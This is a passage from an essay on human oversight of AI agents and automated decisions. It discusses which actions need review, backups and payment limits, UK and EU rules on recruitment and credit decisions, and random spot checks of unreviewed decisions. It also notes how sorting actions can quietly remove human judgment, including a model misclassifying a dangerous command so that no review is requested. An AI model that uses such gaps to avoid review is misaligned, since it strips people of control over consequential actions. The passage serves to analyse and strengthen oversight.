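| Reject a job applicant | Not once somebody else has the job | What an unusual career history means | Have a person decide |

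With the original figures, a deletion that could destroy an agreement worth 5,000 units is worth reviewing, but a change to a draft that costs 20 units to reverse is not. A user who gets four requests a day instead of two hundred may also read them properly, though that depends on whether habit or the volume of requests was making him careless.

Developers can move an action from one category to another by changing the system around the agent. If the software makes a backup before every deletion, the user no longer has to approve each deletion. Payments have a weekly limit because a limit on each payment would not have stopped the forty overpriced orders.

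Commands are harder to sort because the user may be unable to tell what a command will do. Asking about every command would again produce too many requests, so it may be safer to restrict what any command can reach. For example, the agent could work in a copy of the user's files and have no access to his email.

The cost of a review isn't the only consideration when an agent makes decisions about other people. The ICO lists recruitment among the areas where automated decisions can have significant effects. An employer in Britain who lets an agent reject applicants without meaningful human involvement must give them the safeguards, even if reviewing each application costs more than the employer would save.

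### Who decides which actions need a judgment?

One objection is that whoever sorts the actions holds the real control. Someone who can move an action into the unreviewed group can remove the human judgment without openly arguing against it. For example, a bank could describe its program as support for its officers even though they follow nearly every recommendation. Edwin Coe's lawyers write that many organisations use AI hiring tools without realising that the tools trigger duties under data protection law.

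Governments have this power too. The British Act lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that specify when human involvement counts as meaningful. Ministers could use these regulations to tighten the test or to count a quick confirmation as meaningful. EU and national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for police. With an AI agent, the company that makes it usually chooses the default categories, and a language model may classify the commands. If the model misclassifies a dangerous command as routine, the user never gets a request to review it.

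Defenders of sorting can accept that it is a form of control and reply that people can sort actions better than they can approve a thousand a day. People sort rarely and without a deadline, and they can publish their reasons for others to criticise. Sorting is design-level control, so it needs what other design-level control needs, including someone who understands the categories and answers for them. It also helps if that person doesn't profit from leaving actions unreviewed. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require other states to agree to each exception, and in SCHUFA a court rejected the credit agency's own description of its role. A strict default also gives some protection, because a person must judge any action that nobody has thought to sort.

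Somebody also has to check the unreviewed group. Spot checks don't give every applicant a human decision, but they can reveal that the categories are wrong. If 1% of the refusals the bank considers safe are mistaken, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake. An officer who investigates that mistake thoroughly may find that the program handles a whole kind of case badly, and the bank can then send those cases to a person.

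If the checks are real and the person who sorts the actions is independent, this is a good answer to people who want human control mainly to prevent harm, but it won't satisfy Asaro.
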